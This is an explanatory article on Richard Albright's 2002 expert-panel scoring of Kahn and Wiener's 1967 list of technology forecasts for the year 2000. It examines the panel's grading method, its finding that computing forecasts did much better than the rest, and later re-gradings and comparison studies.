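# Albright's 2002 scoring of Kahn and Wiener's technology forecasts for the year 2000

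## The 1967 list and the first counts of its hits

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright (2002) reported in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that a panel of eight experts judged about 45% of the forecasts to have come true in time. The share was about 80% for computers and communication, and half or less in every other field.

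The list comes from Kahn and Wiener's book *The Year 2000: A Framework for Speculation on the Next Thirty-Three Years*. Kahn, a physicist, worked from 1948 to 1961 at the Rand Corporation, a research organisation that grew up around the US Air Force, and became famous there for his studies of nuclear war. In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, a nonprofit research centre that, according to Time's *The Futurists* (1966), studied war and peace "along with the future in general". Wiener chaired its research management council. Luke Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), a review for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), describes how Kahn moved from military strategy to "futurology" in the mid-1960s. Kahn and Wiener assembled the book from five years of work at the Institute.

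The 1967 list grew out of a project of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In January 1964 the social psychologist Lawrence Frank proposed that the Academy set up a commission to write an "Agenda for the Year 2000". The sociologist Daniel Bell became its chairman, the Carnegie Corporation funded it, and the Commission on the Year 2000 held its first full meeting in October 1965. The Academy's journal, Daedalus, printed the first results in a special issue, *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), where Bell explains how the members then divided the work. Kahn and his Hudson colleagues projected trends in population, national product and literacy, and sketched several "alternative worlds". A second group wrote papers on why forecasts in economics, social policy and technology go wrong.

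Bell already shared the second group's concerns. He wrote in the same issue that no reliable methods of forecasting existed, "even in technology", and complained that the press was turning the year 2000 into a craze about gadgets. He cared about whether American institutions could cope with the problems already in view. A list of inventions was therefore a minor part of this project. Later reviewers have often returned to it because most of the book consists of scenarios that are hard to mark right or wrong. Muehlhauser thought the list was perhaps the easiest part to evaluate.

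### Three tables

An earlier version of the list appeared in Daedalus in the summer of 1967, a few months before the book. Kahn and Wiener wrote that each entry was important enough to make a significant change by itself, and that none was just a small improvement on something people already had.

The entries fall into three groups and are not ordered by field or confidence. Kahn and Wiener expected most readers to welcome the first 25 innovations as progress, such as better weather forecasts and stronger materials. The next 25 are controversial ones that a government might prefer to hold back, such as nuclear explosives for mining and large central stores of personal information. They included the last 50 because they found them interesting and wanted to show that anyone could produce a list of a hundred such items "fairly easily". They do not explain in Daedalus how they chose the entries,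 apart from a footnote that thanks four people for suggestions.

The wording varies enormously. These seven, in their Daedalus form, run roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest:

- "Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers"
- "Inexpensive (less than $20), long-lasting, very small, battery operated television receivers"
- "Simple inexpensive video recording and playing"
- "Programmed dreams"
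- "Widespread use of cryogenics"
- "New techniques in the education of children"
- "New techniques for keeping physically fit or acquiring physical skills"

It is easy to check whether satellites broadcast directly to homes in 2000, but much less clear what would have counted as a failure to find new techniques for keeping fit. Twenty-one of the hundred entries begin with "New", and only two include a price, one for the television set above and one for photocopies at less than a cent a page. Some entries also combine several developments. One covers permanent manned satellites, permanent bases on the Moon and interplanetary travel, so a grader in 2000 had to decide how to score a forecast that had partly come true.

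In the book the list became Table XVIII, followed by two shorter tables. Table XIX lists 25 "less likely but important possibilities", the first of which is "true" artificial intelligence. Table XX lists ten radical possibilities that Kahn and Wiener did not believe would happen by 2000, "or perhaps ever". The three tables form a rough scale of confidence, which is unusual in futurist writing and explains much of the later interest.

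### What the authors said about their confidence

Kahn and Wiener expressed varying degrees of confidence in the hundred innovations. In Daedalus they introduced the list as areas in which innovation "will almost certainly occur", but the wording in the heading was only "likely". In the book the wording in the heading was "very likely", and in the text they called innovation in these areas "probable".

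Kahn and Wiener made their fullest statement just before Table XVIII. For each item, they wrote, "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" that the innovation would arrive before 2000, and usually long before. They added in parentheses, "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." The estimates belong to unnamed responsible people, and the percentage is the share of those estimates that Kahn and Wiener would probably endorse.

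Kahn and Wiener considered success by 2000 "substantially less likely" for the items in Table XIX, and called them "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Even money means a one in two chance. A factor of five in either direction gives odds between five to one against and five to one on, which Muehlhauser converts to probabilities from about 17% to about 83%.

In a disclaimer at the front of the book, Kahn and Wiener called their work a framework for speculation and denied that it was an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. A few pages later they warned that the uncertainties are usually very large in any study looking more than five or ten years ahead. They called each of the book's main scenarios a "surprise-free projection", meaning a careful extension of current trends that might be more probable than any single alternative and still be quite improbable.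 In *The Year 2000*, a talk at Tufts University about the book, Kahn gave several reasons for doing such studies but admitted that analysts did not yet do them well enough to trust the resulting guidance.

Whether the disclaimer covers the technology tables is open to interpretation. Muehlhauser thinks it applies to the big scenarios but not to Kahn and Wiener's many specific statements. The press in 1967 seems to have treated the forecasts as predictions. A New York Times News Service report on the Daedalus papers, which ran in New Zealand that August as the New Zealand Press Association's *Year 2000*, used the word "predictions" and picked out pocket telephones, home computers, programmed dreams and artificial moons. When the book came out, Time introduced Kahn and Wiener as "two professional prophets".

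### How to mark a forecast

The Commission had considered how people might later judge its work. In the same issue of Daedalus, the political scientist Fred Charles Iklé asked how one can tell a good prediction from a bad one. He argued that coming true is not enough, because it is easy to make trivial or useless predictions that come true. He also pointed out that a prediction can guide a decision well even if no one can ever verify it.

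Later reviewers have mostly asked the narrower question of how accurate the list was, and they need a few terms to answer it. A **hit** is a forecast that came true by its deadline, so an innovation from Table XVIII that arrived in 2005 is a miss, even if the idea looks good in hindsight. The **hit rate** is the share of a set of forecasts that were hits. The **horizon** is the time between when a forecast is made and the date it is about, which is 33 years for this list. A **long-range forecast** has a horizon of ten years or more.

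**Calibration** is the match between how sure forecasters say they are and how often they are right. Someone who is 90% sure of each of a hundred forecasts is well calibrated if about ninety come true, and **overconfident** if only sixty do. Muehlhauser and others have considered whether Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. Judging this requires knowing how confident they said they were, so the exact words about "90-95 per cent" matter.

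None of these measures shows how hard the forecasts were. A hit rate of 45% would be dismal for a list of near-certainties and astonishing for a list of long shots. To tell the two apart one needs a **baseline**, a simple rival method whose accuracy on the same questions provides a comparison. A poll of experts from 1967 would do, or a plain trend line where the question involves a quantity. (The Commission also spoke of "baselines", but meant by this a set of likely developments from which its discussions could start.)

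### Two verdicts from 1998

For a long time people used the list mainly as a source of anecdotes. At the end of 1997, The Independent still cited Kahn's forecast of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining as an example of how wrong futurists can be. Within months, two economists had examined the whole list.

In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, a June column for the technology magazine Red Herring, the American economist Paul Krugman (1998) used the book to argue that technical progress had been disappointing. By his count, only about a third of the "very likely" innovations had happened, mainly in information processing. He gave Kahn credit for home computers, pocket phones, video recorders and satellite dishes. The misses included new power sources, much cheaper construction and undersea cities. None of the 25 items in the second table had happened either, although even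 odds on each would have implied about twelve.

Krugman added, in the list's favor, that he could not think of one important technology since 1967 that was missing from it. This concerns the share of important technologies that were forecast, rather than the share of forecasts that came true, which is the hit rate. The compliment is weaker than it sounds, because a long list of broadly worded entries will tend to do well on this measure when almost any new material or medical technique falls under some entry.

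He published no marks for individual entries in his count, so nobody can check which thirty-odd he passed. One of his examples of a miss is the housecleaning robot, which he says Kahn regarded as practically certain by 2000. The nearest entry in the Daedalus version is "Automated or more mechanized housekeeping and home maintenance", which a lenient grader might have passed because of ordinary household appliances.

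Krugman was also arguing a case, and his scepticism about technology may well have led him to mark the forecasts strictly. In the same column he predicted that the Internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Econlib (2014) quotes his later admission that he had "greatly underestimated the economic impact of IT".

*Can economists forecast technological progress?*, a 2014 post on the blog Digitopoly, argues that the first entry on the list, the many uses of lasers, deserved more credit than it was given. Lasers made optical-fibre communication possible, and with it much of the Internet, so the post gives Kahn some credit for foreseeing that as well. The point about lasers is fair, but the post makes too much of the entry's place as "number one". Kahn and Wiener put it in the first group as uncontroversial progress and did not rank the hundred entries by confidence.

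In July 1998 the British economist John Kay, in *The future is not what it used to be*, reached much the same verdict from the Daedalus version of the list. He gave no figure and went through the subject field by field. In electronics he found many hits, including automated management, real-time banking, facsimile machines, colour copying and pocket phones. Outside it he found very few:

- In transport the authors had expected personal flying platforms and giant supersonic jets, but crossing the Atlantic in the late 1990s was essentially the same experience as in 1969.
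- In energy they had expected new kinds of power plant and vehicle engine, but most electricity still came from fossil fuels and cars still ran on petrol.
- In daily life they had expected human hibernation, effective weight control and drugs for better memory. Kay wished they had been right.

The two economists disagree about whether Kahn foresaw the home computer. Krugman says he did. Kay writes that the Hudson forecasters missed miniaturisation and cheap processing, and so imagined terminals connected to a giant central machine rather than personal computers. Both can find support in the list. One entry describes home computers that would "run" the household and communicate with the outside world, and another describes shared computers that homes and businesses would use on a metered basis. Since two careful readers can disagree about the list's most famous success, scoring the doubtful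 cases must depend heavily on the grader's judgement.

Kay counts the forecast of automated grocery and department stores as a miss. He says they were technically feasible but people did not want them. Someone who thought the forecast was about what engineers could build, rather than what shoppers would accept, could have counted it as a hit.

The two columns may not be fully independent tests. They appeared a month apart, both criticized the enthusiasm of the time for a "new economy", and Krugman's column ends with the phrase that Kay used as his title. Still, Kay's examples are his own, and anyone can check them against the list. Both men noticed the split between computing and everything else four years before Albright published figures for it.

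## How Albright's panel graded the list, and what it found

Albright had eight people grade the list independently and combined their grades by a fixed rule, whereas Krugman and Kay each graded it alone. According to Muehlhauser, the judges came from a range of scientific fields and from both industry and universities. In an abstract for Bell Labs, the American telephone research laboratory, Albright calls them "knowledgeable technologists and futurists", so at least some of them worked in the profession Kahn had helped to found.

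The main results come from Albright's abstracts, and the grades, the cut-off and the outcomes for individual entries come from Muehlhauser's review. At Muehlhauser's request, Isabel Arjmand, an analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, checked his summary of Albright's findings and agreed that it was correct. Muehlhauser thought Albright's method was reasonable enough that grading the list again himself would add little.

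### Five grades and a cut-off

Each judge gave each forecast one of five grades:

1. Bingo: a remarkable forecast that came true
2. Okay: a good forecast that came true
3. Not Yet: something that might still happen but had not happened so far
4. Oops: simply wrong
5. What?: short for "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight grades for each forecast and counted it as a hit if the average was 2 or lower.

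This scale measures two things at once. The line between Okay and Not Yet separates what had happened from what had not. The other lines depend on the judge's opinion of the forecast, such as how remarkable a success was or how foolish a failure. The average mixes the two, and the results can be odd. All the grades in this table are invented:

| Invented grades from eight judges | Judges who think it happened | Average | Result |
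|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 7 | 2.125 | Miss |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 6 | 2.0 | Hit |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 2.125 | Miss |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 5 | 2.0 | Hit |
| 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 5 | 2.25 | Miss |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 2.0 | Hit |

A forecast can fail when seven of the eight judges think it came true, and pass when only four do. When five judges say yes and three say no, the result depends on how impressed the five were. With six in favour, it can depend on whether one of the two doubters thinks the innovation is still on its way (Not Yet) or will never come (Oops), which should have no bearing on whether it had arrived by 2000.

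An Okay leaves the average at 2, but each Not Yet needs one Bingo to offset it, each Oops two, and each What? three. If no judge is impressed enough to award a Bingo, a single grade worse than Okay turns a hit into a miss. Forecasts that came true but seemed obvious were therefore less likely to count as hits than surprising ones that came true.

The rule is also stricter than a simple vote. A forecast can pass only if at least half of the eight judges think it came true, because five doubters would need five Bingos to offset them and only three judges would be left. But a forecast can have that much support and still fail, as the table shows. If Albright had counted a hit whenever at least half of the panel said the forecast came true, his total would have been the same or higher.

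In a footnote, Muehlhauser raises the related problem that the grades are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. The step from Bingo to Okay may not be as large as the step from Okay to Not Yet, so strictly speaking one should not average them. He guesses that this makes little difference to the big picture, though he did not have the individual grades and so could not try another method, such as taking the most common grade for each forecast. His guess is probably right about the contrast between computing and the other fields, because that contrast is very large. It is less certain for the overall hit rate, because a different rule could turn every forecast whose average fell just above 2 into a hit, and there may have been quite a few of those.

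### What counted as having happened

The five grades also don't define what it means for an innovation to arrive. A judge could look for a working prototype, a product on sale or something in common use. Two judges could agree that Kay's automated stores were feasible but unpopular, yet one could grade them Okay and the other Oops. The scale has no grade for a half-true forecast either, so judges had to choose between Okay and Not Yet for the entry on both space stations and Moon bases.

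In a later study, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts that various writers made in the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army scored them from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true", with 0.5 for half-true forecasts. A technology counted as having arrived if a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. The scientists could skip subjects they did not know well, whereas Albright's panel of eight had to cover everything from farming to missile defence, so many of its grades probably came from people outside the relevant field.

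Kott and Perconti also did not average when their experts disagreed, but took the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the experts who knew the subject best and to clear published evidence. This avoids the oddities in the table above but leaves more to the judgment of the people running the study. Albright's rule is cruder, but anyone applying it to the same eight grades would get the same result.

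### The overall result and the nine fields

Albright's journal abstract says the panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts "good and timely". His Bell Labs abstract says more than 55–60% of the innovations did not occur in the twentieth century. Muehlhauser gives the hit rate as about 45%. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, gives it as more than 40%. The futurist Andy Hines, a former colleague of Albright's, puts it at "40ish%". The 45% figure is at the upper end of the range consistent with these descriptions, though the differences are small.

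Albright sorted the entries into nine fields, given here in alphabetical order:

- Aerospace
- Biotechnology and agriculture
- Computers and communication
- Defense
- Environment
- Health and humans
- Infrastructure and transportation
- Lifestyle
- Materials

About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were hits, compared with about half or less in each of the other eight fields.

If computers and communication made up 15 to 25 of the hundred entries, the panel passed between a third and two fifths of the other forecasts, which is worse than "half or less" suggests. With 15 entries and an 80% hit rate, the field would supply 12 of the 45 hits, leaving 33 for the other 85 entries, or 39%. With 25 entries, it would supply 20 hits, and the rate for the rest would be 33%.

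So wide a gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If computing had 20 entries and 16 hits, a standard statistical test would put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at less than one in a thousand. The test assumes the entries are independent, which is not quite true, and Albright picked out computing after seeing the results, but the gap is large enough that chance remains unlikely after some allowance for both.

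The choice of field for each entry also has little effect on the gap between computing and the rest. Some entries are hard to place: direct broadcasts from satellites could go under communication or aerospace, and lasers fit almost anywhere. Moving two hits out of a 20-entry computing field, however, would lower its rate only from 80% to 78% and raise the rate for everything else from 36% to 38%. The rates for the smaller fields are much less reliable. A hundred entries spread over nine fields average about eleven each, so changing one verdict moves a typical field's rate by nine percentage points.

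### The best and worst forecasts

Muehlhauser lists the four entries with the best average grades and the four with the worst. The numbers are those of Table XVIII.

| Best rated | Worst rated |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, both worldwide and local (71) | Human hibernation for months or years (35) |
| Pervasive business use of computers (74) | Nuclear explosives for digging, mining, power and other uses (27) |
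| Direct satellite broadcasts to homes (82) | Inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence (79) |
| Many uses of lasers (1) | Human hibernation for hours or days (19) |

The four best-rated forecasts all extended technology that already worked in 1967. Companies had been using computers since the 1950s, physicists had built the first laser in 1960, and a commercial communications satellite had been in orbit since 1965. Human hibernation, a lower-rated forecast, had never been achieved.

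The forecast about nuclear explosives is a more interesting failure because it followed official research of the time. In 1967 the US government was running a programme, Project Plowshare, to develop them for excavation and mining. A judge who graded the forecast "What?" in about 2000 knew how that research had ended. Hindsight also affects the grade at the other end of the scale, because a judge deciding whether a forecast was remarkable has to remember or imagine how the future looked in 1967. Pervasive business use of computers may have been a fairly safe forecast then.

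Two of the four worst forecasts concern hibernation, one for short periods and one for long ones, so a single mistaken idea produced two misses. The hits also overlap, since satellites appear in the entries on both cheap communication and home broadcasts. The list therefore contains rather fewer than a hundred independent forecasts, and a different outcome for one technology could have changed several verdicts.

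### Where the judges disagreed

The judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true, which did not surprise Muehlhauser. Some people are stricter than others, and the list's loose wording left much open to interpretation. Averaging over eight judges reduces the influence of any one of them, which is an advantage over a count by one economist with a case to argue. The average still depends on who was on the panel, and two or three more lenient members might have made it noticeably higher.

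Agreement also varied between forecasts. Muehlhauser found that the judges agreed most on forecasts that were fairly straightforward to interpret, such as direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and least on ambiguous ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. The judges of the fitness forecast presumably knew much the same facts about exercise in 2000 but disagreed about what Kahn and Wiener had meant.

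Disagreement of this sort tends to produce misses under Albright's rule, because a judge who likes a forecast can score it only one step below 2, with a Bingo, while a judge who dislikes it can score it three steps above. Vague entries also seem unlikely to earn many Bingos, since it is hard to be amazed that new techniques for keeping fit appeared. Some of the 55 or so misses are therefore probably forecasts whose meaning the panel disagreed about. Hibernation failed for a different reason. It was among the four worst-rated entries, so most judges must have thought it had not happened.

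### Albright's explanation

Albright thinks computing did better because its underlying technologies were improving steadily, and people could already see this in 1967. In the Bell Labs abstract he raises this possibility as a question about Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. The engineer Gordon Moore first published the observation in 1965, and Funk gives the interval as 18 to 24 months. Even at the slower rate, 33 years of doubling multiplies the number of components by about 90,000.

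In the journal abstract Albright sets out how such a trend can sustain itself:

1. Components become more capable, which makes more complex applications possible.
2. They also become cheaper, which lowers the cost of trying out new ideas.
3. More people can then afford to learn the technology and contribute to it.
4. Their contributions improve the components further, and the process repeats.

Albright calls this a "positive innovation loop". A forecaster who noticed it in 1967 could expect computers and communications to keep improving for a long time, without knowing who would invent what.

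Albright presents the trends as an established cause, writing that they "enabled accurate long-term forecasts". Kott and Perconti quote the sentence but call it a hypothesis. That is fairer, because the panel found that the computing forecasts did better, but it did not investigate why.

Kahn and Wiener did not explain how they chose the entries, so nobody knows whether they reasoned from these trends. Kay's complaint that they missed cheap processing suggests that they may not have done so consistently. If they had followed falling costs all the way to 2000, they might have expected families to own computers and left out the entry on metered time on a shared machine. They may have made broad, hopeful guesses about computing that came true because of the trend.

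The make-up of the list adds to this doubt, because nearly every entry is a forecast that something will arrive. Someone who said yes to every proposal would have a high hit rate in a field where almost everything gets better and cheaper, and a low one in a slow field. The 80% for computing could therefore reflect the speed of progress in computing as much as its predictability. Separating the two would also require forecasts that particular things would fail to arrive. Kott and Perconti's military collection includes a few of these, such as a forecast that laser weapons would not be available on ground vehicles or aircraft by 2020.

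Based on this explanation, Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends in the technologies that products are built from, especially where capability is rising and cost is falling together, because falling costs bring in the extra people who keep the trend going. Forecasters who follow this advice would look at chips and optical fibres before telephones and televisions, and would treat a trend in performance alone as weak evidence.

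It is hard to know in advance which trends will last. Airliners had been getting faster for decades by 1967, so the giant supersonic jets that Kay counted as a miss must have seemed likely at the time. Albright's condition about cost would have helped, because supersonic airliners were already proving very expensive to develop, which was a reason to doubt that the trend would continue.

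## Whether other counts and other studies agree

Two more people have graded the list entry by entry since Albright's article. In 2008 Leonard Richardson graded all 135 entries in the three tables and found 27 hits and 22 partial hits. Only one of these, a partial hit, came from outside the list of one hundred. Hines graded only those hundred, and judged that 49% had clearly happened by the turn of the century and another 25% had come close.

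With Krugman's count and the panel's, that makes four. The figures are percentages of the list of one hundred:

| Grader | Hits | Partly true or close | Hits plus half the partials | Hits plus all the partials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krugman | about 33 | not given | | |
| Albright's panel | about 45 | not given | | |
| Richardson | 27 | 21 | 37.5 | 48 |
| Hines | 49 | 25 | 61.5 | 74 |

All four counts put the clear hits below half of the list, but otherwise they differ a lot. Hines counted nearly twice as many clear hits as Richardson, and the share of the list that came true ranges from 27% to 74%, depending on the grader and the credit given for partial hits. If partial hits get full credit, Richardson's total is almost the same as Hines's count of clear hits. The two may have agreed about most of the facts and differed over whether an innovation that had only partly arrived deserved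 full credit, though the totals alone can't confirm this.

Loose wording alone can produce this much disagreement. Kay wrote that the fabrics people wear had not changed much, while Richardson scored a hit for fabrics. Both judgments are defensible, because fibres such as Kevlar had changed body armour by 2000 but not most people's shirts.

Hines's count is weaker confirmation of the panel's figure than it looks, because he already knew the figure, which had surprised him. He had earlier arrived at about 67% for forecasts by himself and his colleagues, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had claimed 78% for his own. Hines then set out to grade Kahn and Wiener more strictly than he usually grades his students, and got a result close to the panel's. The higher rates came largely from forecasters grading their own work, so they are little help in judging whether 45% is unusually low.

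Unlike the panel, Richardson also graded the two tables of less likely innovations. He found 27 full hits among the hundred "very likely" entries and none among the other 35. That split would be very unlikely if Kahn and Wiener had sorted the entries at random. They were too hopeful about all three tables, but they could tell the more likely innovations from the less likely ones.

### Innovations that came late

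In 1998 Krugman counted about 67 of the hundred innovations as missing. He returned to the list in January 2016, in a review of Robert Gordon's history of American growth, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read* (2016). He wrote that a majority of the innovations had not arrived by 2000 "and still haven't arrived, a decade and a half later", and gave the individual flying platform as his example. If more than half the list was still missing in 2016, at most 16 or so of the 67 had arrived late.

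Krugman again did not score individual forecasts, and he was again arguing that progress had been slow, this time partly agreeing with Gordon. However, some of the technologies that arrived late are important.

Entry 68 is about recoverable boosters for economical space launches. The Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters had been parachuting into the sea for reuse since the 1980s, but the Shuttle was never cheap to fly, so a grader in 2000 could reasonably have called the entry half true. SpaceX landed a booster from an orbital launch in December 2015, a month before Krugman's review, flew a used one in 2017, and now reuses them routinely.

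Entry 16, "relatively effective appetite and weight control", took even longer to come true. Kay listed it among the failures in 1998, but few graders would do so now that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved semaglutide for weight loss. The approval came in 2021, after a trial in which patients taking the drug lost about 15% of their body weight on average.

The housecleaning robot, which Krugman noted was still lacking in 1998, came much sooner. Electrolux began selling a robotic vacuum cleaner in 2001, and iRobot's Roomba followed in 2002. The outlook has changed even for the table of less likely possibilities. Its first entry is "true" artificial intelligence, and Krugman wrote in 1998 that none of the entries seemed likely to happen any time soon.

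These late arrivals still count as misses, because the deadline was 2000. A company that had planned around cheap launches or effective diet drugs in the 1990s would have lost its money. Without the deadline, no forecast could fail, because anything that has not happened yet might happen later, and the hit rate would rise every decade even though nobody's foresight had improved. Late arrivals do show that a miss can mean different things. Kahn and Wiener had the right idea about boosters but were about 15 years off, whereas nobody has yet put a healthy person into hibernation for months.

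### Military forecasts for 2020

The contrast between computing and everything else is easier to test on other forecasts than the overall hit rate is. Kott and Perconti took their 81 military forecasts from five very different sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, a US Army project and a war novel. The average score was 0.76 on their scale from 0 to 1. They sorted the forecasts into seven categories:

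| Category | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | Information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | Information | 0.94 |
| Command and control | Information | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | Physical | 0.75 |
| Protection | Physical | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | Physical | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in view | Physical | 0.50 |

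The 38 information forecasts averaged 0.87 and the 43 physical ones 0.65. To test the difference, Kott and Perconti converted the scores into hits and misses, though 71 of the 81 were already 0 or 1. When a score of at least 0.5 counted as a hit, 36 of the 38 information forecasts were hits, against 30 of the 43 physical ones. A chi-squared test gave a p-value of 0.0044, meaning that if the two kinds of forecast were equally likely to come true, a gap at least this large would appear less than once in two hundred tries. When a hit required more than 0.5, the counts were 32 of 38 and 27 of 43, and the p-value rose to 0.035.

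The second result is much weaker than the first, so the strength of the evidence depends on how one counts the half-true forecasts. Kott and Perconti also seem to have looked at the seven averages before they tested the two groups, which tends to make p-values too small. But they were checking a pattern that Albright had already reported, so they had less freedom to choose a split that happened to give a small p-value.

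Contradictory forecasts also contributed to the low score for weapons aimed at visible targets. One source forecast an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another forecast that no ground vehicle or aircraft would have one. Two forecasts about laser weapons contradict each other in the same way. At least two of the nine forecasts in this category therefore had to be wrong. This hardly affects the overall gap. If one forecast in each pair was a hit, leaving out all four raises the physical hit rate only from 70% to 72%.

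Kott and Perconti are wrong to call their overall result of 0.76 "broadly consistent" with Albright's study. They cite his range across fields, from 0.80 for computing to below 0.50 for others. Because 0.76 is an average over their whole collection, it should be compared with the average for Kahn and Wiener's whole list, which is about 45%. The forecasts in their collection did far better than Kahn and Wiener's.

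Their grading was more lenient. They left out statements too vague to assess, gave half-true forecasts partial credit, and accepted an experimental system in any technologically developed country. Most of the forecasts they graded were also made 20 to 30 years ahead, a little less than Kahn and Wiener's 33. Any of these differences could raise the average, and it is hard to say how much of the gap would remain without them.

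They also offer a more generous measure, which counts a forecast as right if it pointed to research that had made progress and was still active. By this measure, 72 of the 81 forecasts, or 89%, were right. The measure might help someone choose what research to fund, but it is a poor test of a forecast. Human hibernation could count as right, for example, because space agencies have paid for studies of it.

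Their other comparison is with a study of mental health care by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011). In 1981 researchers forecast that nine developments would happen by 2011 and that nine others would not. Thirteen of the 18 forecasts (72%) were right. With so few forecasts, someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty. Still, this design has an advantage over Kahn and Wiener's list, because a forecaster could not do well by predicting that everything would happen.

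### A strict rule about timing

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest. They could not explain this from their data. Of the nine attributes they examined, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Their finding therefore agrees with Albright's but supports it only weakly.

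The study is better known for finding that only 14% of forecasts with horizons longer than ten years succeeded, compared with about 38% of those with shorter horizons. The 14% and the panel's 45% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that Kahn and Wiener were remarkably good.

Fye and colleagues required an event to happen within 30% of the forecast's horizon, the time between making the forecast and the date it was for, on either side of that date. Mullins, who used this rule as one of Fye's co-authors, explains it in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). A forecast made in 1967 about 2000 has a horizon of 33 years, so the margin is about ten years and the event must happen between about 1990 and 2010.

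So the rule is more lenient than a deadline towards late events and stricter towards early ones. Mullins applied it to 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, and two of them show both effects:

- Kahn and Wiener forecast that armed forces would use holograms in intelligence photography in 2000. Mullins's team found the first public reports of this in 2006, and counted the forecast as a success.
- They forecast that less-developed countries would hold three quarters of the world's population by 2000. The share passed three quarters in 1978 and was about 80% in 2000, so the forecast failed.

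Under a deadline the first would be a miss and the second a hit. The robotic vacuum cleaner would pass under the 30% rule, while SpaceX's boosters and semaglutide came too late even for that. Direct satellite broadcasts to homes, one of the panel's four favourites, began before 1990 and would have come too early if the target were the single year 2000. (Mullins makes an exception for forecasts that state a range of dates, and the heading of the list does mention the last third of the century.)

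Twelve of the 32 forecasts (37.5%) succeeded. Many of the 32 are figures for population, employment and output from elsewhere in the book, so this is not a fifth count of the list. The result suggests that the list was about as accurate as the rest of the book, as far as such different scoring rules can be compared.

Mullins's results also suggest that the 14% may not hold generally. She examined only forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, and 47 of the 128 about technology (37%) succeeded under the same rule. Success rates were similar across horizons, at 34% for ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues had removed forecasts with horizons over 20 years as outliers, so their 14% does not cover forecasts as distant as Kahn and Wiener's. The choice of documents seems to matter at least as much as the horizon.

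### Why computing forecasts did better

Three studies with different graders and different forecasts found that forecasts about computing or information technology were more accurate than others, so the advantage is probably real. Its cause is less certain. Albright credits steady trends in capability and cost, which can be examined using later research on technology prices.

Exponential trends also occur outside computing. *Anticipating the Next Technology* (2021) cites a study by Nagy and colleagues that fitted such trends to 62 technologies. The trends differ mainly in speed, which matters a great deal for long-range forecasts.

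Farmer and Lafond (2016) worked out how much in *How predictable is technological progress?*. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant amount each year, plus a random shock. Call the standard deviation of the shocks K. A forecaster estimates the constant from m years of data and extends the trend for τ years. The variance of the error is then

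K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend, which the forecaster repeats every year, so this term grows with the square of the horizon. With ten years of data and a horizon of 33 years, the terms are 33 and about 109, so most of the uncertainty comes from the trend estimate. The typical error is about 12 times K.

Suppose two imaginary technologies each have ten years of past data. The cost of the first falls by 40% a year, with a K of 0.25. A forecast 33 years ahead could easily be wrong by a factor of 20, but even if the cost ends up 20 times higher than forecast, it will have dropped to about a millionth of its starting level. The cost of the second falls by 3% a year, with a K of 0.1. Its forecast is typically wrong by a factor of only about three, but that is enough to make it unclear whether the cost will fall at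 all. The best guess is a drop to 37% of the starting level, and a typical error upward would mean a rise of 20%.

A forecaster is therefore likely to make a much larger error about the price of the fast-improving technology, but is much safer in predicting that it will become cheap. Kahn and Wiener's entries mostly depended on predictions of the second kind. They could predict that businesses would use computers everywhere without predicting what a computation would cost in 2000. This supports Albright's explanation, but it also means that the panel's 80% does not show that computing was predictable in detail.

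It is still hard to tell at the start which technologies will quickly get cheaper. Farmer and Lafond compare nuclear power with solar panels, which both came into practical use in the late 1950s. Over the following decades, the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States roughly doubled or tripled, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of more than two thousand. Both are energy technologies, and energy was one of the fields where Kahn and Wiener did badly. If Albright is right, the useful division is between technologies whose costs keep falling and the rest, and the computing forecasts did well because most computing technologies were in the first group.

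A regular trend in performance may not be enough to make forecasts accurate. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, published in War on the Rocks, Kott describes a long-run performance curve for direct-fire weapons (those aimed at a target in view). Yet forecasts about these weapons had the lowest average score of his seven categories. Such a curve can indicate how powerful the weapons of 2020 will be, but not whether that power will come from a laser, an electromagnetic gun or a better shell, which is what most of the forecasts were about.

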